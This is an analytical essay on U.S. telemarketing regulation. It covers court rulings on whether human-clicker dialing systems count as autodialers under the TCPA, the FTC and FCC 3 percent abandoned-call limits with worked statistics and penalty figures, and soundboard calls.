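The judges reasoned that no call went out unless a person clicked. In *Strauss v. CBE Group*, a 2016 Florida case, a debt collector called the same person 26 times. It made the first two calls with a predictive dialer because it wrongly believed the number was a landline. After learning that the number belonged to a cell phone, it made the other 24 through a clicker application. The judge held the company liable under the TCPA for the first two calls but not for the other 24. According to insideARM, a trade publication for debt collectors, the judge stressed that the clicker system needed a human at the moment of dialing.

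Later that year, another Florida court applied the same reasoning to HCI. Stellar Recovery had used it to try to reach a Dish Network customer but called Eduardo Pozo instead, 16 times by its records and more than 40 by his account. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, HCI placed a call only after a clicker confirmed the number, and it had no algorithm to reduce the time agents waited between calls.

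Magistrate Judge Anthony Porcelli also had to address the FCC's 2015 position that a machine's capacity includes its "potential functionalities". He acknowledged that Stellar could hire programmers to rewrite HCI so that it dialed by itself, but he called that a "pointless endeavor" and said the mere possibility did not make HCI an autodialer. A Michigan judge quoted the passage with approval in *Smith v. Stellar Recovery* (2017). Stellar had made some of its calls to Smith with a second system, and Manatt's *Defendant's Calling System Ruled Not an Autodialer* notes that the company conceded this system was an autodialer because it had no clickers.

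Melanie Glasser's lawyers argued that pressing "Make Call" on Hilton's system only put a number in a queue, and that software dialed it later. Their expert, Randall Snyder, accepted that people took part in the process but denied that they took part in the dialing. The trial judge replied that it did not matter what dialed the number, since no call could go out until an agent had sent the number to the server. Snyder's distinction is technically accurate but too broad. Software also dials the number when someone presses the call button on a cell phone, so on his view nearly every modern call is automatic.

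Judge Jeffrey Sutton used the same comparison in the appeals court's opinion, *Glasser v. Hilton Grand Vacations Company, LLC* (2020). In a passage that the law firm Severson & Werson reproduces, he reasoned that nobody would say a smartphone dialed automatically when its owner told it to call a stored contact. Likewise, with Hilton's system, "[a]n employee's choice initiates every call". A colleague disagreed with him about whether dialing from a list was enough to make a system an autodialer, but agreed with him about the employee's click.

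The comparison holds for the mechanics of dialing but for little else. A smartphone owner chooses whom to call, has a reason for calling, and stays on the line to talk, whereas Hilton's dialing agents worked through a list the company had compiled and left the talking to someone else. Sutton also added "(or several contacts)" to his example, which would help a company whose employees launched five or ten calls with one click. If that still counts as human dialing, it is hard to say how many calls per click would be too many.

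California judges also had to distinguish *Marks*, in which switching a system on had not counted as human dialing. The trial court in *Meier* reasoned that the clickers did more than switch the system on. Allied pressed "play" once per campaign, but the clickers had to keep clicking throughout, and each click coincided with a call. The court conceded that one click might seem minimal but said that the clicks together were not. This last point is odd, because it shows that people clicked a great deal but doesn't show that any particular call depended on more than a reflex.

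A debt collector called Michelle Ammons's cell phone 77 times in 73 days, sometimes up to five times a day. She answered five of the calls and twice told the company to stop. In *Ammons v. Diversified Adjustment Service* (2019), her lawyers argued that HCI was "[t]ransparently designed to insert an unnecessary person into the process" and that the person should therefore not count. The judge, in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, did not dispute that HCI was designed this way. He answered only that an autodialer must be capable of dialing automatically, and HCI was not.

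That reading of the scope condition is hard to fault. A caller who gives up automatic dialing only to avoid the TCPA has still given it up. But the reading leaves open whether the public gained anything from the change.

The judge in *Ammons* quoted an observation from an earlier opinion that every court to consider HCI's clickers had ruled the same way. That unanimity carries somewhat less weight because several of the plaintiffs were poorly placed to argue their side. Meier had no lawyer, Ammons disclosed her expert's report too late for the court to consider it, and Pozo's expert had apparently never examined HCI. A LiveVox executive, Laurence Siegel, supplied much of the technical evidence in case after case. But better litigation might not have changed the result on the click, since both sides usually agreed about what the clicker did and disagreed only about whether it was enough. The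 weak opposition matters more for a different question, on which the courts relied heavily on LiveVox's account of its servers and code.

### Whether an autodialer next door counts

Meier also argued, more cleverly, that if the whole LiveVox platform was the "equipment", it plainly had the capacity to dial without a person. Allied could use LiveVox's automated dialer as well as HCI. To switch a campaign from HCI to the automated dialer, someone only had to stop the campaign, click "requeue", pick the automated dialer from a drop-down menu, click "requeue" again and press "play". The phone numbers stayed in the database throughout.

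The court accepted his account of the steps and agreed that the FCC's 2015 ruling on companies that split a dialer between them gave him some support. But it ruled against him because the two dialers used separate servers and queuing software, and because HCI's own software could not launch calls unaided. The court reasoned that the statute concerns what the equipment can do, so what the customer could do by choosing different equipment did not matter.

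In *Meier v. Allied Interstate LLC* (2022), three Ninth Circuit judges agreed that separate dialing programs are not one machine just because they share a database. They noted that a user could not simply flip a switch, since changing dialers involved "no fewer than five steps", but five steps is not much of a barrier. Their better reason was that treating the programs as one machine would greatly extend the TCPA. A small business that dialed every call by hand through a cloud service could be deemed to use an "autodialer" because the same service also sold one.

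The trial court counted only the components that had handled the calls to Meier, so the equipment included the shared database but not the automated dialer connected to it. This approach is workable, but it makes "capacity", the word Congress chose, mean little more than "use".

The Third Circuit took a broader view in a case against the student-loan company Navient. JD Supra's *Post-Facebook v. Duguid Litigation Roundup (UPDATED)* reports that the judges counted a dialing system and a separate database server as one piece of equipment because, according to its manual, the dialer could not work without such a server. Navient still won because it had not used a random or sequential number generator to make the calls.

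The argument came up again in *Wofford v. Portfolio Recovery Associates* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Gail Wofford, who had received hundreds of calls from a debt collector and also had no lawyer, compared LiveVox's platform to a car with an engine capable of 120 miles per hour. Judge Rita Lin replied that LiveVox had in effect fitted this customer's car with a device that kept it from going faster than 60. The reply fits Wofford's case, where the debt collector used a version built for it and did not have access to LiveVox's other platforms. It would fit Meier's case less well, because Allied also had a more capable LiveVox system available.

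### Texts, welcome messages and batches

The strongest rulings against callers involved systems where nobody clicked for each call. In 2019 a New York judge, Laura Taylor Swain, held that Quick Connect, another LiveVox product, was an autodialer. A collection company had used it to call Alejandro Jiminez more than 300 times about a debt owed by the previous holder of his number. An algorithm calculated how many calls to place to keep the company's representatives constantly busy. An appeals court set the ruling aside in light of *Duguid*, and Swain then ruled for the defendants (Swain, 2022, *Jiminez v. Credit One Bank, N.A.*).

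The lender Santander argued that any human intervention should exclude a predictive dialer from the definition of an autodialer. The plaintiffs replied that some human intervention is inevitable. Severson & Werson quotes the court's conclusion that Santander's system was an autodialer because it dialed automatically from a set customer list.

Text messages made it harder to decide what counts as human intervention. In *Marks*, the Ninth Circuit had treated a gym's texts as automatic even though an employee set up each batch. Hilton Grand Vacations, which wanted to distinguish its own system from such cases, cited two similar decisions to the Supreme Court. In *Blow v. Bijora* (2017), the Seventh Circuit looked for human involvement at the "precise point of action", when software sends the texts to hundreds or thousands of phones, and found that none was necessary. In *Duran v. La Boom Disco*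 (2020), the Second Circuit compared clicking "send" on a mass-texting program to flipping an "on" switch, but considered tapping a name in a digital phonebook a form of dialing.

According to Severson & Werson, a trial court in Georgia had reached a different conclusion in 2016, holding that a texting platform was not an autodialer when an agent had to log in, decide whom to text, write the message and personally send it.

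That judge had a point. The gym's employee made nearly every decision about the texts, including their content and timing, while HCI's clickers made almost none. If human intervention meant human judgment, the gym would have had the stronger case. But the clickers acted once for every call, and the gym's employee acted only once for the whole batch.

Yahoo's welcome messages show that one human act per message was not always enough either. Yahoo ran a service that let people send messages from a computer to a cell phone. When someone used it to message a new number, Yahoo also automatically sent that number a text explaining the service. In *Sherman v. Yahoo! Inc.* (2015), the company argued before the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California that its texts required human intervention. The court refused to end the case on that ground, finding that a reasonable jury could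 decide an autodialer had sent the welcome text. Phillips (2015) quotes this finding in *Definition of an Autodialer a Question for the Jury* and concludes that there was no longer a bright-line rule about what counts as human intervention.

A person's action triggered each of Yahoo's texts, but that person was trying to send a friend a different message and had not asked Yahoo to send an introduction. One possible test is therefore whether the person acted in order to send the message in question. HCI passes this test because clickers know they are launching calls.

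Peer-to-peer texting used the clicker's method for text messages. A political campaign, for example, uploads a list and drafts a message, and a volunteer then presses "send" separately for each recipient. In June 2020 the FCC's consumer bureau ruled on a petition from the P2P Alliance, a group representing providers and users of these services. The bureau decided that a platform is not an autodialer merely because people use it to text a large number of phones. If the platform cannot send a text without a person actively dialing each number, it is not an autodialer. The bureau did not rule on whether any particular platform met that standard.

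The bureau set aside one of the FCC's original reasons for restricting autodialers when it treated volume as irrelevant. A platform that lets a volunteer send texts as fast as they can tap would still qualify as manual.

Before *Duguid*, the main systems came out like this:

| System | What a person does | What sets the timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveVox HCI | Clicks once for each call | The clicker, once a number appears | Not an autodialer |
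| LiveVox Quick Connect | Uploads a list | An algorithm | Autodialer, in the 2019 *Jiminez* ruling |
| The gym's texting service | Chooses recipients, message and time | The employee, once for the whole batch | Could be an autodialer |
| Yahoo's welcome text | Sends a different message to a new number | Software, in response to that message | Question for a jury |
| Peer-to-peer texting | Presses "send" for each text | The sender | Not an autodialer, if no text can go out otherwise |

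A test based only on who starts the process would excuse every system in the table, because a person always does something first. A test based on who sets the timing would treat the gym at least as favorably as the clickers. A test based on whether the system could dial alone clearly separates HCI from Quick Connect, but a court must first decide where one system ends and the next begins. The rule that best fits most of the results requires one deliberate human act for each call or text.

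*Duguid* made much of the debate over clicks irrelevant to the federal definition. The Ninth Circuit ruled against Meier first because Allied had uploaded its own list of numbers, and it discussed the click only as an alternative ground. *Ninth Circuit Rejects FN7!* (2022), a post on TCPAWorld, a blog for TCPA lawyers, said that clicking to dial "doesn't really matter anymore".

### What the click did for the people called

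There is little sign that the clickers exercised any judgment. Ammons and Collins both said the calls continued after they asked for them to stop, and Pozo said the same happened after telling Stellar it had the wrong person. In each case, someone had to click before every further call. Lawsuits are a skewed sample, since a call that a clicker skipped would not appear in a court opinion. But it is hard to see how a clicker could have known which calls to skip, because the complaints went to the closers, who did not launch the calls.

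A better question is whether the click slowed the calling or raised its cost. The two *Meier* opinions do not report how fast Allied's clickers worked, how many it employed, or how many closers each clicker served. Hilton Grand Vacations told the Supreme Court that it had gone to "considerable expense" to comply with the FCC's view, but gave no figure.

The companies' own behavior is more informative. The autodialer restriction covers cell phones but generally not home lines. The student-loan company that called Collins used HCI for cell phones and Quick Connect, which had some predictive features, for landlines. The collector in *Strauss* apparently did much the same, since it used its predictive dialer on a cell phone only by mistake. These companies used clickers only where the law gave them a reason to, which suggests that they used them for legal reasons and that clickers cost something.

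The clickers may not have cost very much. A clicker who needs ten seconds per call could launch 360 an hour, or 2,880 in an eight-hour shift, so four clickers could handle Allied's 10,000. At three seconds per call, one clicker could almost do it alone. The Dutch call center mentioned earlier made about 31 attempts an hour for each representative. If Allied's closers needed a similar number, a clicker working at the slower speed could keep eleven or twelve of them supplied, adding about 9 percent to the wage bill if everyone earned the same. The faster speed would add under 3 percent. Both speeds are guesses, and these estimates leave out the time closers would lose if people paced the calls less well than an algorithm. That lost time might cost more than the clickers' wages.

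A defender of the click can argue that it protects people even if the worker exercises no judgment, because paying someone to click can make mass calling too expensive. At $15 an hour and ten seconds a call, each click costs just over four cents. Suppose a seller wants to call a million numbers at random and expects one $100 sale from every 10,000 calls. The campaign would bring in $10,000, which might be profitable with an automated dialer. But a million clicks would take about 2,800 hours and cost roughly $42,000, so the seller would not make the calls.

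This seems basically right and fits the history. The callers who alarmed Congress in 1991 dialed indiscriminately because each additional call cost them almost nothing. A small charge on every call hurts campaigns most when nearly all their calls are wasted.

The friction of clicking protects the public from callers who do not care whom they reach, but it does very little for someone like Ammons, whom a company is determined to reach. By the same arithmetic, the 77 clicks it took to call her cost about $3.20, and a collector trying to recover a debt from a particular person will pay that. If HCI had been an autodialer and Ammons had not consented to the calls, the TCPA would have entitled her to at least $38,500 in damages for them. Someone in her position needs a rule about the calls themselves, such as the federal debt-collection law that prohibits collectors from making a phone ring repeatedly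 with intent to annoy or harass, whether a person or a machine dials. Pozo lost his TCPA claim over Stellar's calls, but insideARM reports that his claims under the debt-collection statute survived.

Companies could also easily reduce this friction, because the courts required a click but didn't specify how long it had to take. A company could redesign the screen so that clicking took one second instead of ten, or move the job to a country with lower wages, and its system would be just as "manual" as before. The Michigan judge in *Smith* seems to have recognized this. Manatt quotes a description of HCI as "clearly an advanced and efficient method of contacting debtors".

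A click also did not ensure that anyone would be ready to talk. Hilton Grand Vacations asked the Supreme Court to imagine that it had hired the singer Billy Joel to dial numbers by hand as fast as he could, while other employees spoke to whoever answered. Hilton admitted that this could cause "awkward pauses and dropped calls" if Joel got ahead of them, but said that nobody would doubt a human had placed every call. It said its real system did not let agents launch calls when no seller was free. Yet the screens at both Hilton and LiveVox had a counter for customers on hold, which would be unnecessary if someone were always free to take the call. Hilton was right that the pauses had nothing to do with human intervention as the courts defined it, but they were a big part of why people hated these calls.

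## Abandoned-call limits and the measurement of human availability

Separate rules cover the pauses that Hilton Grand Vacations conceded to the Supreme Court. Since October 2003, telemarketers have had to limit how often someone answers the phone and finds nobody there. These rules apply whether a person or a computer started the call, so hiring people to click to start calls doesn't help a company comply. It needs salespeople who are free when the public picks up. The test is the share of answered calls that the company abandons, which a token human can do little to improve. The weakness of this test is that the company's own software determines which calls to count.

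### Why predictive dialers abandon calls

A dialer cannot predict which of its calls a person will answer. Suppose that ten agents are free and that people answer 30 percent of calls. If the dialer places ten calls, on average three agents get a conversation and the other seven wait. To get about ten answers on average, it has to place 33 calls. But the number of answers varies. Three agents stay idle if only seven people answer, and three people get silence or a hang-up if thirteen answer.

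If the dialer places n calls, the binomial distribution gives the chance that exactly k people answer as C(n, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(n−k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k calls out of n. With ten agents, the dialer abandons k − 10 calls whenever k is above ten. On average, a round of 33 calls produces 9.9 answers and 0.99 abandoned calls, so 10.0 percent of the people who answer reach nobody. A round of 26 calls produces 7.8 answers and 0.22 abandoned calls, or 2.9 percent, and one more call would raise the rate to 3.6 percent.

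The same calculation shows what different limits would cost the company:

| Limit on abandoned calls | Most calls per round | Answered calls abandoned | Conversations per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, ever | 10 | 0% | 3.0 |
| 1 percent | 22 | 0.9% | 6.5 |
| 3 percent | 26 | 2.9% | 7.6 |
| 5 percent | 28 | 4.5% | 8.0 |
| No limit, dialing for about ten answers | 33 | 10.0% | 8.9 |

These figures assume that the dialer places all its calls at once, that every call has the same independent chance of being answered, that no answering machines pick up, and that no agent becomes free during the round. A real dialer places calls continuously, forecasts when agents will finish talking, and can make a person wait up to two seconds for an agent. It also has to estimate the answer rate, which changes through the day. The exact numbers will differ in practice, but the trade-off between idle agents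 and abandoned calls will remain.

Large call centers abandon a smaller share of answered calls at the same dialing pace. A center with 100 free agents that places 330 calls is dialing as many calls per agent as the center with ten agents and 33 calls, but it abandons only about 2.9 percent of answered calls. A uniform limit therefore restricts small centers more than large ones, a point that came up repeatedly in the arguments over how to measure the rate.

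### The rule and its safe harbor

The FTC prohibited abandoned calls in its 2003 amendments to the TSR. The prohibition covers both "hang-up" calls, where the dialer disconnects, and "dead air", where it keeps the person on a silent line in case an agent becomes free. Trade groups had argued that the agency could not regulate such calls because a call without a sales pitch was not a telemarketing call. The agency replied that, under that reading, telemarketers could abuse people in many ways as long as they made no sales pitch.

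The agency then added a safe harbor, meaning a set of conditions that protect a company from enforcement if it meets them. As adopted in 2003, there were four:

- The company uses technology that ensures it abandons no more than 3 percent of calls answered by a person, measured each day for each calling campaign.
- It lets the phone ring for at least fifteen seconds or four rings before giving up on an unanswered call.
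- If no agent is available within two seconds of the person's completed greeting, it promptly plays a recording with the seller's name and telephone number.
- It keeps records showing that it met the first three conditions.

A company must meet all four conditions to qualify for the safe harbor. If it abandons 2 percent of its calls but plays no recording, it doesn't qualify, and each abandoned call violates the rule. The agency required the recording because it thought silence frightened people more than the pause did. AARP, which represents older Americans, had described people wondering whether a burglar was checking if they were home.

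Three days before the rule was due to take effect on 31 March 2003, the FTC (2003) postponed it to 1 October. Dialer manufacturers and call center operators had sworn that some companies could not reach 3 percent in time and might have to break the rule or close. The agency decided that this harm "narrowly" outweighed the harm a six-month delay would do to consumers.

The FCC's *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking in CG Docket No. 17-59* (2025) explains that the agency adopted its similar limit after Congress told it to "maximize consistency" with part of the TSR. The FCC used the same 3 percent limit and ring time, but it measured the rate over 30 days and, at first, let a telemarketer combine all its campaigns. It also refused the industry's request to override state laws on predictive dialers and abandoned calls, so states could impose stricter rules.

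### Zero, three or five percent

Consumer groups and state law enforcers wanted a limit of zero. A representative of the state attorneys general told the FTC that an abandoned call was basically a "prank call". The National Consumers League later argued, as the FTC recorded in 2008, that telemarketers who overbook their agents pay nothing to the people they leave on a dead line, whereas airlines have to compensate passengers left behind by overbooked flights. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse added that any allowance makes enforcement harder. Someone who gets a hang-up from a caller listed as "out of area" can't tell whom to complain about or whether the call was within the allowance.

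At the other extreme, the American Teleservices Association opposed any limit. Many companies favored 5 percent, the figure in the voluntary guidelines of the Direct Marketing Association (DMA), a trade group. But several industry representatives admitted at an FTC forum in 2002 that some telemarketers routinely exceeded 5 percent, and the DMA said it had trouble enforcing its guideline.

The FTC thought that a limit of zero would effectively ban predictive dialers, and it accepted that their efficiency had value, some of which might reach customers as lower prices. It chose 3 percent partly because two telemarketers said they could meet it. Sytel, a dialer maker, had asked the FTC not to set a lower limit, and California's utilities regulator had found that most responsible users were already near 3 percent or could get there with a little reprogramming. That finding is somewhat at odds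 with sworn statements, made a few months later, that some callers needed more time, although "most responsible users" allows for exceptions.

The table above gives the FTC's choice some support. In that example, replacing a guarantee of no abandoned calls with a 3 percent limit raises the average from 3.0 to 7.6 conversations per round. Raising the limit to 5 percent adds less than half a conversation, or about 6 percent, while the number of abandoned calls rises by two-thirds. Most of the benefit of dialing ahead comes from the first few percentage points of allowed abandonment, so the industry's case for 5 percent rather than 3 was fairly weak, at least for centers that could forecast well.

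The same reasoning could justify a lower limit. At 1 percent, the company would still get 6.5 conversations per round, more than double what it gets without dialing ahead. We can't calculate whether the higher limit's extra conversation is worth its extra abandoned calls, because that depends on how we weigh a salesperson's wasted time against a stranger's fright.

Three percent is also a lot of calls. The FCC estimated in 2003 that telemarketers were making 104 million calls a day. If people had answered 30 percent of them and every telemarketer had used its full allowance, they could have abandoned about 940,000 calls a day without leaving the safe harbor.

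### Calls that never enter the count

The abandonment rate covers only calls that a person answers, so a company can lower it by hanging up before anyone answers. Suppose the dialer in the example places 33 calls and drops every line still ringing as soon as the tenth person picks up. Its abandonment rate is zero because it never has more than ten people to connect, but on average about one person per round reaches a phone that has just stopped ringing.

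Sytel told the FTC that such early hang-ups were widespread, and one trade group argued that telemarketers should be allowed to hang up after a single ring if no agent was available. The FTC responded with the ring-time condition, without which the 3 percent limit would have been almost meaningless. It took the DMA's guideline of four rings or twelve seconds and lengthened the time to fifteen seconds to give elderly and infirm people longer to answer.

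Many dialers analyze the first moments of a call to detect whether a person or an answering machine has picked up. During this analysis, a person who says "hello" hears nothing. The two-second limit pressures companies to make the detection fast, and the American Teleservices Association asked for a four-second limit instead.

The detector can also mistake people for machines. Suppose 10,000 people answer and the software hangs up on 2 percent of them for this reason. Those 200 calls are abandoned under the rule's definition, since a person answered and no agent came on the line, but the dialer's log lists them as answered by machines. If the company then abandons 3 percent of the remaining 9,800 calls, it records 294 abandoned calls and a rate of 3 percent. The true figure is 494, or 4.9 percent. An inspector who checked only the log would conclude that the company had complied, even though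 nobody had falsified the records.

The abandonment rate also depends on whether the company divides by call attempts or by answered calls. The Dutch call center described earlier abandoned 1.9 percent of its call attempts, but only five or six of every 31 attempts ended as completed calls. If every answered call was either completed or abandoned, the center abandoned about 10 percent of answered calls. The real share may have been lower, since some answered calls may have been neither. The FTC avoided understating the rate by using answered calls as the base.

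### Averaging one campaign with another

A telemarketer that reached the same number of people for each of two clients could abandon 6 percent of calls for one and none for the other, and report an average of 3 percent. The FTC used this example in 2003 to explain why each campaign had to meet the limit separately. It was concerned that companies would give the worst service to the people they valued least. In its 2006 proposal, the agency said a telemarketer might offset a high rate in poor neighborhoods by abandoning no calls in rich ones.

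Industry groups called this fear unfounded, arguing that companies pay for lists of likely buyers and so have no reason to annoy anyone on them. This is reasonable, but some likely buyers are much likelier than others. A fundraising firm told the FTC that it had no donor groups of more or less value, but said in the same comment that it might need ten calls to get one pledge from people who had never given, while calls to previous donors could bring pledges three times out of four. Such a firm probably would not be equally careful with both groups if the rules let it choose.

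The DMA also claimed that pooling couldn't do much harm, because a low rate in a small campaign can't offset a high rate in a large one. The FTC pointed out that a large campaign's low rate can offset a small campaign's high one. For example, if a large campaign reaches 90,000 people and abandons 2 percent of the calls, and a small one reaches 10,000 and abandons 12 percent, together they abandon 3,000 of 100,000 calls, or 3 percent.

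The agency therefore kept the requirement to measure abandoned calls separately for each campaign. It defined a campaign as the offer of the same good or service for the same seller, whatever the script or terms. This definition prevents a company from relabeling one campaign as several, or several as one. But a company selling one product nationwide is running one campaign, so it can still abandon 6 percent of calls in poor areas and none in rich ones, as long as its overall rate stays within the limit. The FTC's remedy stops a telemarketer from favoring one client's customers over another's, but it still allows much of the discrimination that the agency gave as its reason for measuring by campaign.

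In 2012 the FCC also began requiring a separate rate for each campaign, which removed the main remaining difference between the two agencies' rules.

### From one day to thirty

The DMA petitioned the FTC to replace the daily measurement with a 30-day one. Its first arguments did not persuade the agency. The DMA said that companies running several campaigns found the daily limit "virtually impossible" to meet because their dialers managed the average across all campaigns, but the FTC noticed that the limit was supposed to prevent this practice.

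The DMA and the American Teleservices Association then made a better argument about small calling lists. Dialers work from statistical estimates, and estimates from small samples are unreliable. According to the two groups, some dialers needed about 15,000 names and seven or eight agents on a campaign to stay within the daily limit. If more people than expected answered late in the evening, the company had no time to lower its abandonment rate. One telemarketer said it had to shut campaigns down every day and run them manually to be safe.

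A simple calculation supports measuring the abandonment rate over 30 days instead of daily. Suppose each answered call has a 2 percent chance of being abandoned. If 10,000 people answer a company's calls each day, its daily rate will practically never exceed the 3 percent limit. But if only 100 people answer, four or more of them will get an abandoned call about one day in seven. The smaller company would regularly break a daily limit even though its calls are no more likely to be abandoned. Over 30 days it reaches 3,000 people, and the chance that it abandons more than 3 percent of those calls is negligible.

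Nearly all of the 144 individuals who commented on the proposal, along with nine consumer advocates, opposed any change that might increase abandoned calls. One commenter feared that an irresponsible company could break the law for a month with impunity. The National Consumers League favored the daily limit because it made companies watch their dialers closely. The group said it would also be good if the limit sometimes forced companies to dial manually, because manual dialing does not result in abandoned calls.

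The FTC adopted the 30-day measurement anyway, effective October 2008, with a shorter period for campaigns that end sooner. It argued that opponents were really objecting to companies using the full 3 percent the rule had always allowed. It conceded that abandoned calls might increase modestly, because companies had been staying below the limit to guard against late spikes. When critics complained that the industry had offered little data, the agency answered that the point required "only a rudimentary understanding of statistical theory".

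The statistics do justify a longer period for a company that has bad days by chance, but the same allowance is open to a company that plans them. Suppose 10,000 people answer each day. For six days the company dials aggressively and abandons 11 percent of answered calls, and for the other 24 days it abandons 1 percent:

- Six days at 11 percent come to 6,600 abandoned calls.
- Twenty-four days at 1 percent come to 2,400.
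- The total is 9,000 out of 300,000, which is exactly 3 percent.

Under the daily limit, the company would have been outside the safe harbor on six days. Under the 30-day limit, it stays inside all month, even though one in nine people who answered on those six days found no agent on the line. It abandons no more calls in total than if it had abandoned 3 percent every day, but it can now choose when to save money on agents, and the people it calls on those days are more likely to get an abandoned call.

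At least one firm told the FTC that it wanted this flexibility within the day, so that it could abandon more calls between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., when fewer people are home, and fewer calls in the evening. That might reduce the total number of abandoned calls, but the people home during the day include many of the older people AARP was worried about.

A commenter suggested allowing an abandonment rate of 4 or 5 percent per day instead of 3 percent over 30 days. This seems like a better compromise than the FTC's. With a daily limit of 5 percent, the careful company that reaches 100 people a day would exceed the limit on only about 1.5 percent of days, and no company could lawfully abandon 11 percent of its calls in a day. But large centers, whose rates hardly vary, could stay just under 5 percent permanently. Adding a monthly limit of 3 percent would prevent that but make the rule more complicated.

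Any averaging period can also change behavior in unintended ways. Bank of America warned that a company whose abandonment rate had gone above 3 percent in a short campaign might keep calling just to bring the rate down. The extra calls would disturb more of the people the rule was meant to protect.

### Penalties

The FTC brought a series of cases in which abandoned calls were at least part of the charge. The FTC listed these among others in 2008:

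| Company | Year | Civil penalty | Amount suspended | Abandoned calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirecTV | 2005 | $5.3 million | None | Number not given |
| The Broadcast Team | 2007 | $2.8 million | $1.8 million | Over 64 million |
| Craftmatic | 2007 | $4.4 million | None | Millions |
| Guardian Communications | 2007 | $7.8 million | $7.65 million | Number not given |
| Voice-Mail Broadcasting | 2008 | $3 million | $2.82 million | Over 46 million |
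| Star Satellite | 2008 | $4 million | $3.925 million | 80 million |

The agency suspended the amounts in the fourth column because the companies could not pay. The four companies with suspended penalties owed $17.6 million but had to pay only about $1.4 million, or 8 percent. Star Satellite had to pay $75,000, which is less than a tenth of a cent per abandoned call, while the earlier estimate of a clicker's wages was just over four cents per call. A company that expected to pay so little would have had no financial reason to hire anyone. However, it could not have counted on such leniency in advance, and DirecTV and Craftmatic got none.

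Most of these penalties also covered other violations, especially calls to numbers on the do-not-call registry. Several of the largest cases involved companies that sent millions of prerecorded messages with no agents waiting, so every answered call was abandoned by definition. The list is good evidence that the FTC acted against companies that made no attempt to have a person available, but it is only weak evidence that anyone was checking whether ordinary call centers stayed at 3 percent or rose to 6.

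Compliance would have been difficult to check. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse complained that the main enforcement tool was the telemarketer's duty to keep its own records. The FTC had insisted on records because the DMA had trouble with its voluntary guideline, and it expected dialers to produce them routinely. But a dialer's records repeat its mistakes, including every person it misclassified as an answering machine.

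Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, addressed that problem directly. It also used a 3 percent figure, but measured it over 24 hours and expected companies to add an estimate of the people their detection software had mistaken for machines. It fined HomeServe, which sells home-repair cover, £750,000 in 2012, and the telephone company TalkTalk the same amount in 2013. Under a revised policy in force since March 2017, Ofcom no longer treats a rate below 3 percent as safe from enforcement. It can act against any repeated abandoned or silent calls and gives priority to the most harmful cases. This removes a target at which companies could set their dialers, but also some certainty about what is lawful. The American safe harbor provides both.

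### Whether the limit still matters

It is hard to tell how far the limits reduced abandoned calls. In 2003 the FTC predicted a substantial reduction, but three years later it received mostly complaints. One person reported at least seven abandoned calls a day. A police detective wrote that residents were filing reports because they took the silent calls for harassment by someone they knew. People who write to a regulator are not a representative sample, and their letters can't show whether the problem had been worse before the limits.

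Even a clear decline in abandoned calls would be hard to attribute to the 3 percent limit. The do-not-call registry opened the same year and cut the number of telemarketing calls that registered households could expect, which would have reduced abandoned calls even if the abandonment rate had stayed the same. The most frightening calls also came from companies that ignored the rules. The FTC noted that an anonymous hang-up violates its caller-identification and recorded-message requirements, whatever the company's abandonment rate, and doubted that companies already breaking those rules would obey a stricter one.

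In October 2025, the FCC asked for comments on whether to eliminate its 3 percent limit and its ring-time rule. It suggested that the rules might have become unnecessary because dialers have improved and now appear to use AI, and because telemarketers have an incentive to avoid annoying potential customers with dead air. It also asked whether repeal would harm consumers, whether it would spare callers the burden of tracking their calls, and whether Congress's 2003 instruction to be consistent with the FTC requires the FCC to keep the rules.

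The technological argument is weaker than it sounds because better software does not necessarily reduce abandoned calls. In the calculations at the start of this section, a dialer given the exact answer rate still abandons 10 percent of answered calls if it is set to keep ten agents fully occupied. Better software can forecast when agents will be free, and perhaps which people are likely to pick up, so that a company can hold more conversations at the same abandonment rate. But the company still decides how fast to dial, and it may prefer to use the improvement to reduce its agents' idle time.

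The argument from incentives could also have been made in 2003, when some companies were exceeding even their own trade association's limit. It is most convincing for a company calling its existing customers. A company calling strangers, few of whom will ever buy, loses little if some hang up annoyed. In 2008 the industry made a similar argument to the FTC, saying it had no motive to abandon calls to less valued people, but the FTC declined to rely on the industry's good faith.

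Repeal would also affect callers unevenly. Telemarketers under the FTC's jurisdiction would save little, because they would still have to meet the TSR's nearly identical conditions and keep the same records. Repeal would mainly benefit banks, airlines and other callers that only the FCC can regulate, since its rule is the only federal limit on their abandoned calls. The FCC recognized part of this problem when it asked whether applying the FTC's limit to some callers and not others would confuse callers and consumers.

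In September 2026, the FCC circulated a draft order in the same proceeding, mainly about how people can withdraw their consent to robocalls. The draft did not address abandoned calls and stated that the issues it left out "remain pending for future consideration".

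## Soundboard calls, AI voices and the live speaker

A telemarketer can have an agent ready for every call without letting the agent speak. Some call centers have had agents play recorded clips instead, and calls with AI-generated voices don't require an agent. Federal law restricts calls that use artificial or prerecorded voices, no matter how the caller dials. The telemarketing industry has argued that these restrictions should not apply when a live person chooses the recordings.

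### Recorded clips and a live listener

With soundboard software, an agent holds a conversation by playing recorded clips. The agent listens to the person who answered and clicks on the clip that best fits what they said. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Soundboard Association v. U.S. Federal Trade Commission* (2017), the agent can also speak directly when no clip fits, and the customer may or may not find out that a human is there.

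In 2008 the FTC amended the TSR to prohibit telemarketing calls that deliver "a prerecorded message" unless the person called has agreed to them in writing. The court said the amended rule made robocall marketing prohibitively expensive. Before the rule took effect, the telemarketing firm Call Assistant asked the FTC whether soundboard calls complied.

Lois Greisman, an official in the FTC's marketing practices division, replied in September 2009 that the rule did not prohibit them. She wrote that the rule was aimed at calls that allow no interaction, which lack "a live agent who controls the content and continuity of what is said". Her letter was informal staff advice. Midpage (2018), a legal research service, notes that she relied on Call Assistant's own description of its system.

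The rule's wording did not mention live agents, so Greisman had in effect added a condition on its scope, much as the FCC had done when it described autodialers in terms of human intervention. Her condition was easier to justify than one a click could satisfy, because the human was supposed to listen to people and answer them.

### One agent with one call, or with three

An agent who plays clips is idle while each clip runs, so the call center has a reason to assign the agent several calls at once. If a customer typically talks for five seconds and the next clip lasts ten, the agent needs to listen only a third of the time, and a manager might decide that one agent can handle three calls.

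But customers on separate calls don't take turns speaking. If the three conversations are independent and each customer speaks a third of the time, then when one starts to speak, the chance that at least one of the other two is already speaking is 1 − (2/3)², or 56 percent. With two calls, it is 33 percent. The agent will therefore often miss part of what someone says and have to guess at a reply or play a vague recording.

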